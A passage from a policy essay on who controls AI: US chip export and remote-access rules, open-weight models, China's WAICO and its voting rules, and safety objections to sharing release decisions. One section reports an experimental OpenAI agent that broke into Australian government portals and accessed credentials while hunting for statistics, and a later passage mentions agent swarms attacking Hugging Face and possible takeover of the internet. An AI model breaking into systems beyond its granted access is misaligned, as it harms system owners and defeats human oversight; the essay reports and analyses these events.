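If the ministry's assistant instead runs in a data centre in the country's capital, patients' records can stay in the country, and its courts and police have authority over the building. If a local company owns the chips, they will still be there after a foreign supplier leaves.

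If the ministry uses a closed model, the developer, or a foreign cloud company acting for it, usually keeps control of the parameters and can disable the model. If that happened, the ministry's nurses would have no assistant until someone installed and tested another model. A complete American package could make this worse, because the buyer might lose its security software and applications at the same time. But the exports programme also allows a company to include an open-weight model that it has adapted. A buyer could ask for one, along with the right to keep running it after the contract ends.

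Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed American licences to send the most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says that American officials see an unacceptable risk of chips from these countries ending up in China, and that the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. The United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An African ministry using the Emirati initiative could therefore depend on both the Emirati and American governments, since its Emirati supplier may need American permission to buy chips.

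According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement in the five countries, provided the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Brazil without the licence that a Brazilian competitor would need. This favours the kind of national data centre that the host country controls least.

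The rule also covers how the chips are used after delivery. A data centre anywhere in the world needs American authorisation if it uses these chips to provide more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100s to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed can need new authorisation if their use changes. Under earlier American guidance, renting out computing power was not subject to these controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

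The rule has a reasonable purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says it should stop restricted companies from getting around export controls by using computers in third countries. A ban on selling chips to a company achieves little if the company can rent the same chips in a neighbouring country. But a Thai company that has paid for its chips now needs the US government's permission to accept some customers, so in Grossman and Hart's terms, the US government has kept some of the residual rights over the chips.

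Even if the United States refused all further supplies, the data centre would decline slowly. If 5 per cent of its chips failed each year and it could not replace them, about 86 per cent would still work after three years. By then its bigger problem would probably be that competitors elsewhere had much better chips.

### What remains with an open-weight model

If a health ministry runs an open-weight model on its own chips rather than a rented cloud service, its nurses can keep using the model without interruption when the developer or its government withdraws support. The ministry loses help with security problems and perhaps access to the next version. It also has to employ people who can maintain the system.

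After the Fable order, Sridhar Vembu, who founded the Indian software company Zoho, urged Indian organisations to adopt smaller Indian and Chinese open models. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026), he explained that India could not easily build a rival to Fable because the most capable models cost huge sums to train and the chips are restricted. He would rather the government spent tens of billions of dollars on something else. Smaller models are less capable, but they need fewer chips, so they reduce a country's exposure to restrictions on both models and chips.

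The Atlantic Council compares the Fable order with American controls on encryption in the 1990s, when companies sold deliberately weakened security software abroad. The United States relaxed those controls partly because open-source alternatives were available and partly because European countries and businesses pushed for change. European Union members benefited first, and African countries benefited later without having shaped the outcome. The parallel with AI is incomplete because the largest AI models, unlike encryption, don't run on ordinary computers.

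CSIS's *An Open Door* presents open-source AI as a way to narrow the digital divide, and warns that countries unable to adapt models to their needs risk a new kind of digital colonialism. It also discusses the dangers to national security, which may justify developers withholding their most dangerous models.

The ministry could use both forms, running the best available model over the internet and keeping a smaller open one ready on a few chips of its own. If the supplier left, the nurses would still have an assistant, though a worse one. Paying for two systems may be worthwhile for hospitals but not for translating tourist brochures.

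### Whether wide use gives a country bargaining power

Supporters of these programmes argue that users gain influence as their numbers grow. Meridian International Center's *Betting on Billions of Builders* argues for American partnerships by pointing out that people across the developing world will choose which hardware and software to build on. The American government wants them to choose American products, which gives it a reason to keep users satisfied. When the International Trade Administration opened the exports programme, it said it hoped the next generation of AI infrastructure would rest on "American technology, standards, and values".

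The programme's rules support this argument, since a company's proposal generally has a stronger case if it targets a market where American involvement could decide whether buyers choose American or Chinese technology. Governments that might buy from China can therefore expect more attention, and perhaps better prices or loans, than those that have already committed themselves.

But heavy use can also strengthen the supplier. Suppose a service is worth 30 a year to a country and earns its supplier a profit of 4. If the country has no alternative, it would lose 30 if the service ended and the supplier would lose only 4, so the supplier can raise the price with little fear of losing the customer. If the country keeps an open model that is worth 25 after its costs, it would lose only 5 by leaving, and the supplier has to take its complaints more seriously. Wide use therefore helps a country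 bargain if its users could switch to another service.

With that kind of bargaining power, a country could ask for lower prices, better performance in its languages, or a chance for its own doctors to test an update before it takes effect. It could also ask for guaranteed notice before a service ends, but a company can promise notice only of its own decisions. Anthropic had to obey the American government's order on the evening it arrived, so a country that wants protection against such orders would also have to negotiate with Washington.

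## The World AI Cooperation Organization: membership, benefits and votes

A government that worries about orders from Washington can turn to China instead, which offers cheap models and training. Since July 2026 China has also offered membership of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an international organisation. Representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai on 16 July to sign its founding agreement. Unlike customers of the American exports programme, WAICO members have votes, but only on some of the decisions that affect them.

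### From proposal to ratification

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). No country formally announced it would join until the signing a year later, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The first signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. Eight more countries signed at the end of July 2026: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) gives the dates. By November, China counted 38 founding members.

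The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that the original 29 signatories included no member of the G7 or the European Union. None of the eight later signatories belongs to either group. The organisation therefore includes China, where Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are based, but not the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

India stayed out too. It sent a fairly junior delegation to the Shanghai conference and is the only founding member of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, that did not sign, according to *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* in India's World. But Indian companies already use Chinese open-weight models to save money, so India gets one of the main benefits without joining.

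SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* cites a Chinese estimate that 37 of the members have nearly half of the world's people. Ordinary population figures suggest the share is closer to 40 per cent, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of those people.

In November China announced that it was the first country to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The Russian government accepted it later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect, so the date can only be right if a third country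 had joined China and Russia by then.

### One vote each

Russia's foreign ministry has published the text of the agreement, and Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through it article by article. WAICO has only two organs, a Council in which the members make decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects its own chairperson, with attention to geographical balance.

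The Council can make decisions only when two-thirds of the members are present. It tries to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, a proposal passes with the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. Magliveras describes no veto and no extra votes for China.

With 38 members, the rule works like this:

- **Everyone attends and votes:** A proposal needs 26 votes, so any 13 members can block it. China would need 12 partners.
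- **Only the minimum attends:** The Council can meet with 26 members, and 18 votes are then enough.

Formally, this is much more equal than the arrangements based on investment. Togo would have about 0.03 per cent of the shares in MacAskill's international AI project, but in WAICO its vote counts as much as China's. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), a Chinese official said privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly. In a Council of 100, China would need 33 partners to block a proposal, but it evidently doesn't expect the new members to vote against it often.

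Decision-making could be less equal in the early months. Magliveras warns that if only three countries had ratified, two would make a quorum and a single vote in favour could carry a decision. The other country present would have to abstain, since one vote out of two is less than the required two-thirds. The problem would disappear as more signatories ratified.

Members pay yearly contributions based on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, under which richer countries generally pay more. The Council sets the amounts and can take account of each country's level of development. Unlike in the IMF, paying more doesn't bring more votes. WAICO may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, or earn it from projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese AI company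 could therefore pay for a training centre in Lusaka if the Council approved.

Funding may still give a member influence beyond its vote. If China paid for most of the programmes, a government that relied on them would hesitate to join 25 others in outvoting China. Any member can leave with a year's notice, and the organisation would probably not survive if China left.

China's other formal roles are more modest. As depositary of the agreement, it receives ratifications and other notices, a clerical job that international law requires it to do impartially. It also hosts the headquarters in Shanghai. A host can obstruct an organisation's work because it controls who enters the country. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly in New York, and the Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. A separate agreement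 between China and the organisation would normally determine how far China could do something similar.

### Who decides about Chinese models

WAICO's stated aims include making AI safe and available to all and narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries. The agreement limits it to civilian AI. Magliveras lists its functions:

- matching members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them;
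- helping members to build up their skills and institutions;
- coordinating AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- supporting scientific cooperation and open-source development;
- promoting global governance of AI in line with the work of the United Nations;
- cooperating with other international organisations.

None of these functions gives the organization the power to inspect a laboratory, stop a training run or decide whether a company may release a model. This is true of Chinese companies as well as American ones.

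Setting standards is the closest the organisation comes to giving its members a say in what AI companies do. Magliveras suggests that it might produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. If the Council agreed on a safety test for powerful models and China wrote it into Chinese law, Togo would have helped to decide what Moonshot AI had to do before releasing a model. But the organisation's role in coordinating rules doesn't by itself oblige China to adopt them, and the test would not apply to American laboratories unless the US government chose to adopt it too.

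China showed little interest in going further when it chaired the conference that followed the signing. In its Chair's Statement, reprinted in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026), China called on leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence" and to deploy frontier models safely. The statement set no limits and assigned nobody to check compliance. China also asked countries to encourage open-source sharing but to "respect the independent choices of enterprises".

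Those choices matter a great deal to members. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model just before the conference, and Chatham House says the model ranked in the top three on one index of model performance. But Chinese agencies have since discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' models, according to a Financial Times report that Chatham House cites.

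Such a restriction would be less sudden than the American order on Fable, because countries would keep the copies they already have. The agencies could decide on it without consulting the Council, even though cheap open models are one of the best reasons to want a close relationship with China.

Members could try to use their votes here, for example by proposing that any member planning to restrict open models give the others six months' notice. The proposal would arguably fit WAICO's function of supporting open-source development, and 26 members could pass it over China's objections. China might ignore it, but it would then be rejecting a request from an organisation it founded to give developing countries more influence. Even if China complied, the other members would gain only the right to be told in advance.

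China and the United States discuss incidents involving frontier systems in a separate dialogue that does not include WAICO's other members.

### What members expect

Most of the members' public requests are for access. Hun Manet, Cambodia's prime minister, called for developing countries to have more access to advanced models and computing power, according to an AI-generated summary published by Caixin Global. Open weights provide the models but not the computing power. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1,400 gigabytes, the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips.

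Iran made a similar request at WAICO's first summit, held in Beijing. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian foreign ministry official asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models, and complained about technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures". Iran is under American sanctions, so it has more to gain than most members from a supplier outside American control. Iran also proposed that WAICO create a department for AI ethics, a change to how the organisation works that could give members some influence over its agenda.

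President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev wants Kazakhstan to host a regional WAICO office for Central Asia. The office would bring the country jobs, attention and perhaps some influence over local programmes, but it would not give Kazakhstan another vote. Tokayev also said that AI governance should cover everything from semiconductors to ethics, which would take WAICO well beyond training courses.

António Guterres, who represents no member state, made the clearest call for shared authority. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that he told the conference "every nation needs a seat at the table" and that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. According to Caixin Global's summary, he also asked for affordable computing and for model-testing standards that countries would recognise across borders.

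In his speech to the conference, Xi Jinping mostly offered access. Besides the training places China had promised, he announced centres for applying AI, run with the African Union, BRICS and other groups, and said that 30 countries would get to use a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. These could be very useful even to countries that have no vote on them, since a flood warning that arrives a few hours earlier can save lives.

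Xi also wanted countries to coordinate their rules and standards and to agree on a global framework soon. That would give developing countries a part in writing common rules, but he didn't propose any international power over China's own laboratories. His demand that AI remain under human control wouldn't create such a power either, because in China, as Chatham House observes, this means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration.

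BRICS had combined the two kinds of request a year earlier. In a statement on AI governance issued at their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, BRICS leaders called for wider access to AI and for a representative system of governance centred on the United Nations. Magliveras mentions a suggestion that WAICO grew out of this statement. The overlap in membership makes that plausible, though India's absence from WAICO shows that not every BRICS government wanted to move the work to a new body in Shanghai.

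### A voice for developing countries, or influence for China?

Xi presents WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South. Guterres called it a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a body of post-Soviet states, similarly hopes for balanced rules that reflect the interests of countries still building their digital capacity.

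The voting rule gives this view some support, because it partly addresses Wagner's complaint about standards. Her country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was not among the 37 members that SESEC lists, but neighbouring Congo-Brazzaville was. If the Council adopts a standard for medical chatbots, Congo-Brazzaville will have had a chance to speak and vote on it first, which it did not have when the G7 agreed its principles on AI.

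Others see the organisation mainly as a way to extend Chinese influence. Basu (2026) argues in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that Beijing has moved on from infrastructure and technical standards to reshaping the norms and institutions of AI governance. India's World quotes him as saying that China hopes to win support in the Global South for its "state-centric governance vision". Chatham House thinks that China wants to use these countries to help set international rules.

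Cronin warns of a "tech trap" in an article for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. He compares it to the debt trap that critics accuse China of setting with its Belt and Road loans for roads and ports. Researchers have disputed how well that description fits the loans, and it fits open-weight models even less well, because downloading a model creates no debt.

India's World argues more convincingly that dependence can build up through everyday use, as programmers learn Chinese models and ministries write their rules around Chinese standards. The Business Times likewise argues that WAICO doesn't need formal authority to shape how people use AI. In the last week of June 2026, Chinese models processed 78 per cent more text than American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models. The figure leaves out most people who use ChatGPT or Claude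 directly, so it overstates China's share of the whole market, but it shows that many developers already choose Chinese models.

These two views of WAICO are compatible. Togo can gain a real say over a technical standard while China gains Togo's support at the United Nations, and both governments may consider that a good bargain.

The disagreement is about how independent the Council will be, and the Council has almost no record yet. SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership. Who runs the Secretariat will be an early indication, because its staff will probably draft most of what the Council votes on. The response to Iran's proposal for an ethics department could be another, since the idea came from a member other than China and, according to an Iranian official, several other members liked it. A vote on something that China opposed would be more informative than either.

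## Safety objections to giving more states decision rights

If the World AI Cooperation Organization, or another body with members from every region, could stop a company from training or releasing a model, developing countries would have much of the say they have asked for. But some people who worry about dangerous AI would object, because a fair procedure can produce a dangerous result. They might fear that decisions would come too slowly, members would veto good rules, secrets would leak, governments would choose growth over safety, or careful developers would lose their lead to careless ones.

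### The intrusion into an Australian portal

These objections compare shared control with the present arrangement, which has already failed at least one country that has no say in it. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was trying to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model struggled to find the figures and broke into systems that held non-public information, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI's models also entered the systems of three other Australian bodies, including a crime statistics bureau.

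Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents the government released in November. The agent entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, but told Australia only on 10 September, 83 days after it happened. It emailed an address that the public uses to report security problems, and officials first noticed the email the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

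The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model reached any patient's records. Its first email also said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, but A News reports that OpenAI's later public account said it had. The government was also investigating, but it relied heavily on OpenAI to learn what had happened. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

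OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Australia shares some of the blame, because its government systems missed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would ask why. An Australian vote on OpenAI's training might not have prevented the breach. But the present arrangement also exposes outsiders to harm, so people who object to sharing control have to show that it would make matters worse.

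### Too slow for AI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei describes political institutions as slow compared with AI. He likens them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Over four years, he writes, AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic similarly says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that governments took decades to build the inspection systems and trust behind nuclear treaties, and that "we don't have that long".

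International bodies can be even slower than parliaments. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved a larger Board of Governors in 1999, but the change still hasn't taken effect because too few of them have accepted it.

But changing an institution's constitution takes much longer than using a power it already has. The American government cut off foreign access to Fable 5 in one evening. A treaty could give a small standing committee the power to suspend a release for 30 days while the other members decide whether to extend the suspension. Members would have to negotiate this power only once.

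The risk from a slow vote also depends on whether companies must wait for members' approval. If a company can go ahead until members object, the vote may come after the damage is done. A slow institution is therefore safer if companies have to wait, although waiting delays useful products and may harm patients who need a new medical system.

Amodei no longer wants companies to go as fast as they can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that they should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure and would leave more time for public deliberation. If companies did slow down, an international body would have fewer decisions to make in a hurry.

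The objection is more convincing when members have to write technical rules. A test they agree on this year may be useless in two years. They could agree on what the tests are for and leave the details to expert staff, but then they would have less say over what a company must do.

### What a veto does to a safety rule

Having more members also means that more governments could block a good rule. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) gives the example of the United States, which ended a decade of work in 2001 when it rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. Ryan still favours broad participation and concludes that governments should start designing inspections for AI early.

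Imagine a sound rule that requires companies to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose each member has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly blocking the rule, and that no member's mistake makes another's more likely. If the rule needs everyone's consent, it passes only when nobody makes the mistake:

- **5 members:** 0.95⁵ = 0.77, so the rule passes 77 per cent of the time.
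- **29 members**, as many as first signed the World AI Cooperation Organization's agreement: 0.95²⁹ = 0.23, or 23 per cent.
- **191 members**, as in the nuclear treaty: 0.95¹⁹¹ = 0.00006, or about once in 18,000 attempts.

The veto causes the problem, and members can have a say without one. If the 29 members decided by a two-thirds majority, ten of them would have to make the mistake to block the rule, and the chance of that is less than one in a million.

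However, governments don't make mistakes independently, because they read the same reports, hear from the same lobbyists and follow their allies. Suppose all 29 rely on one safety study that has a 5 per cent chance of misleading them all. The rule then passes 95 per cent of the time, whether it needs unanimity or two-thirds. Shared mistakes make unanimity less of an obstacle than independent ones would, but they also remove most of the protection that majority voting offers.

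Many governments also deliberately block rules that would disadvantage them. A majority can outvote a small country that does this, but a country with frontier developers may refuse to join a decision-making body unless it gets a veto.

One compromise is to make blocking harder without abolishing it. At the World Trade Organization, a ruling in a trade dispute takes effect unless every member, including the country that won, agrees to reject it. But the organisation appoints its appeal judges by consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until no judges were left by the end of 2020. Countries that lost a case could then still appeal, but there was no one to hear the appeal. An AI body that abolished vetoes over its safety rules would also have to prevent vetoes over its budget and appointments.

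### When any developer can act alone

Vetoes look much more attractive when the decision is whether to release a dangerous system. Suppose five developers could each release a system that would do serious harm, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. If all five have to agree, they release it only when all of them are wrong, which has a probability of 0.05⁵, or about one in 3 million.

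Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why acting alone is so risky. In their model, several people could each take the same step, and all of them care only about the common good. The process has three stages:

1. The step has a true value for everyone, which may be negative, but nobody knows what it is.
2. Each person estimates the value with some random error, and the errors are as likely to be too low as too high.
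3. Anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead.

The most optimistic person therefore decides for everybody, and the more people there are, the more optimistic that person is likely to be. Winning bidders at auctions often pay too much for the same reason. If the true value is −1 and the typical size of an error (its standard deviation) is 1, each person has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about half.

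One of the paper's examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them there in the mid-nineteenth century, but in 1859 one landowner decided that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

People can reduce the problem without a vote by allowing for it when they decide. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that someone deciding alongside three others should act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 1, because an estimate just above zero is too likely to be the group's most optimistic mistake. But a developer that follows this advice may lose customers to one that doesn't.

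Errors of judgement can also keep a safe system off the market. If release needs everyone's agreement, and each of the five has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, that system will be blocked 23 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give Security Council vetoes as an example. A majority rule makes both mistakes rare, provided the errors are independent.

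| Who must agree to a release | Harmful system released, independent errors | Safe system held back, independent errors | Either mistake, if all five always err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 23% | Almost never | 5% |
| Three of the five | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| All five | Almost never | 23% | 5% |

The last column shows why it matters who takes part. If all five developers use the same safety test and the test misses a danger, requiring all five to agree is no safer than relying on one. In reality, developers' mistakes are probably partly shared and partly independent. Suppose a shared mistake misleads everyone 2 per cent of the time, and independent mistakes raise each developer's total error rate to 5 per cent. Someone then releases the harmful system about 16 per cent of the time if any developer can act alone, and about 2 per cent of the time if all five must agree.

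Reviewers from other countries could help with shared mistakes if they tested different things, such as how a model behaves in Swahili or how it affects a hospital with few staff, but they would add little if they only read the developer's report. They also wouldn't worsen the unilateralist's curse, because a vote for Kenya on whether OpenAI may release a model doesn't allow Kenya to release one. The number of parties that can act alone stays the same.

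*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disputes the idea that acting alone is usually bad. It points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to conform. Majorities have often been wrong, and people who published unwelcome findings without permission have often been right. However, society can dispute a published finding and eventually reject it, but it can't recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its parameters.

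### What members would need to know

Members can't judge a dangerous system without learning something about it, and what they learn may be dangerous too. For example, a government voting on a model's ability to help design a virus might want to see the instructions the model gave. Bostrom and colleagues' first remedy for the unilateralist's curse is to share information, but they recognise that people sometimes disagree about whether to disclose that very information.

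A single delegation can leak a dangerous result, so the risk grows with the number of delegations. If each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking one, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with five delegations and 44 per cent with 29.

Delegates could often decide without seeing the dangerous details, however. They need to know whether a model gave an expert substantial help with a pathogen, but not what it told the expert. Nuclear inspectors already check enrichment plants without giving centrifuge designs to every member state of their agency. Secrets also leak when no international body is involved. In the 1970s, A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs to Pakistan from his job in the Dutch enrichment industry. AI laboratories may be no safer. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, writes that they are not on track to protect themselves against another state's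 spies.

Amodei wants every frontier company to give independent evaluators ongoing access much like that of employees, and has committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check training as well as finished models, and would report incidents. Other countries could help choose the evaluators and receive their conclusions. A government that sees only the conclusions has to trust the evaluators, and it will trust them more if it helped choose them.

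Adan and colleagues likewise look for ways to widen participation while addressing frontier states' security concerns. They propose aligning countries' interests, designing institutions that more countries can take part in, and giving assurances about safety.

Some forms of benefit sharing pose a greater risk of spreading dangerous capabilities than giving more states a vote does. Open weights and unrestricted compute can both spread such capabilities, but a delegate who votes on a summary of test results does not receive model weights or compute. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing benefits could give more people access to dangerous systems or worsen a race between developers. They suggest starting with low-risk benefits, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development.

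### Countries that want growth first

Governments that want AI to make their countries richer may vote for weak safeguards. The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* contrasts Western fears of extinction with the hopes of developing countries, which want AI to help them skip stages of development, as mobile phones let them skip landlines. When Amodei called for slower progress, leaders of the BRICS countries were celebrating AI's "immense opportunity" for growth, though they also mentioned safety.

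A government can have good reasons to accept more risk. Suppose a new medical model would save 20,000 lives a year, mostly in countries with few doctors. Delaying its release by six months for more testing would then lead to 10,000 preventable deaths. Suppose also that releasing it now would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people. That is also 10,000 expected deaths, so the two options are equal by this measure. A country with few doctors might well favour release, while a country with plenty might prefer to wait. Neither would be careless, but by choosing release the first country would also be accepting a risk on behalf of the second.

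But poor countries don't always prefer growth to safety. At the same BRICS summit, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, supported Amodei's call for external checks and government oversight. Ryan argues that developing countries are among the most exposed to AI's biological and cyber risks, because their hospitals can't handle a sudden rush of patients and their infrastructure is poorly defended. He would give the countries most at risk a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting.

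Keeping the decision in Washington does not guarantee caution either. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Australia and 21 other countries called for global oversight of AI on 21 September. These governments might be stricter than the American one if they had a say.

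Members could also require a simple majority to add a safeguard but a three-quarters majority to remove one. A group that wanted faster growth could then weaken the rules only with wide support. But useless rules would also be hard to remove, and they could keep small developers out of the market.

### The lead of the careful developers

Amodei's September essay contains the most important objection for this argument, because he wants global coordination but sets a condition on it. Two developments convinced him that companies had to slow down. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which made progress much faster, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

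Under his plan, companies would first admit the evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

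Amodei wants any global decision on the pace of AI development, especially in the near term, to be one that "protects the lead of the US and its allies". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes him as saying that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. For example, if American companies were eight months ahead, they could safely slow down by up to eight months. If a world body made them pause for a year while Chinese companies carried on, the Chinese companies would end up four months ahead. Amodei expects that the Chinese companies would then take the risks the Americans had avoided, and that China could dominate democracies militarily even if nothing went wrong.

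Others share his premise. Anthropic argues that the political system where the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for its use, and that responsibility should rest with elected governments. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time to manage risks and a stronger position in negotiations.

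Parrack thinks the United States can slow down without falling behind. In his view, its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much compute, rather than a research lead of a few months. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. The Americans could then devote some months to safety work and still keep up. His argument depends on export controls continuing to work. It also weakens only the case for hurrying, since a government with a large lead may see even less reason to share control of AI.

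People also disagree about which developers are careful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, so Amodei has a large stake in any rule about who may go ahead. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to let someone else decide. Shultz denies that American companies are carefully preventing AI from escaping control. Amodei admits that Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe. The leading developer isn't necessarily the most careful, and may have got ahead by taking risks.

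In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong. In that case, a lead in AI would protect democracies only if they had also solved the safety problem.

The condition may also make the third step harder to reach, because China has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it permanently behind. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to exclude China from AI governance. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race in which the leader would pause but the laggard would use the pause to catch up. The laggard stops racing once it comes to believe a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought,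 but restricting its chips doesn't have the same effect. The model is a simplification, but it suggests that sharing evidence about accidents could do more to bring about an agreement than export controls.

Verification is a problem for both Amodei and his critics. During the Cold War, states could use satellites to count each other's missiles, but from outside, a data centre training a more capable model looks the same as one answering users' questions. If nobody can check whether China is complying with a pause, the pause won't reassure the US government.

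The objection is therefore strong against a power to stop only American companies, but much weaker against a stop that applies to every developer and lapses if inspectors can't confirm that all have complied. It is also not a reason to deny allies a say. Australia is presumably among the allies whose lead Amodei wants to protect, yet it learned about the intrusion from an email to a public inbox.

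### Stopping, blocking and obtaining

The objections conflate three rights that carry different risks: the right to stop a system's release, the right to prevent other countries from adopting a protective rule, and the right to obtain a model or the chips to build one.

Of these, the right to stop a release is the safest to share widely, because a mistake usually means delay and the members can reverse it later. But no single country should be able to stop a release on its own. If each of 29 countries had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly stopping a safe system, there would be a 77 per cent chance that at least one would do so, and companies would soon look for a way around the rule. Requiring five countries to stop a release would reduce the chance of a wrongful stop to 1.4 per cent.

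Requiring five countries to agree to a stop wouldn't let many dangerous systems through. Even if each country had only a 30 per cent chance of recognising the danger, at least five of the 29 would recognise it 96 per cent of the time. This calculation again assumes that countries judge independently, so they would need their own experts or at least access to several different tests. A time limit on each stop, with a larger majority needed to extend it, would reduce the harm from mistakes and from governments trying to extract money from a company.

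A single country should rarely have the right to block a safeguard. Each additional veto makes it more likely that a sound rule will fail, and the danger it addresses continues in the meantime. Governments can discuss a safeguard, propose changes to it and vote on it without having a veto. A country that would bear most of the burden of a rule could ask for money or more time to comply.

How many countries can safely have a right to obtain an AI system depends on the system. A weather model or a tool for reading X-rays could go to almost all of them. But each new recipient of a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks adds another chance of theft or misuse. Access over the internet is safer than a downloaded copy because the provider keeps control of the model, which also lets the provider revoke access.

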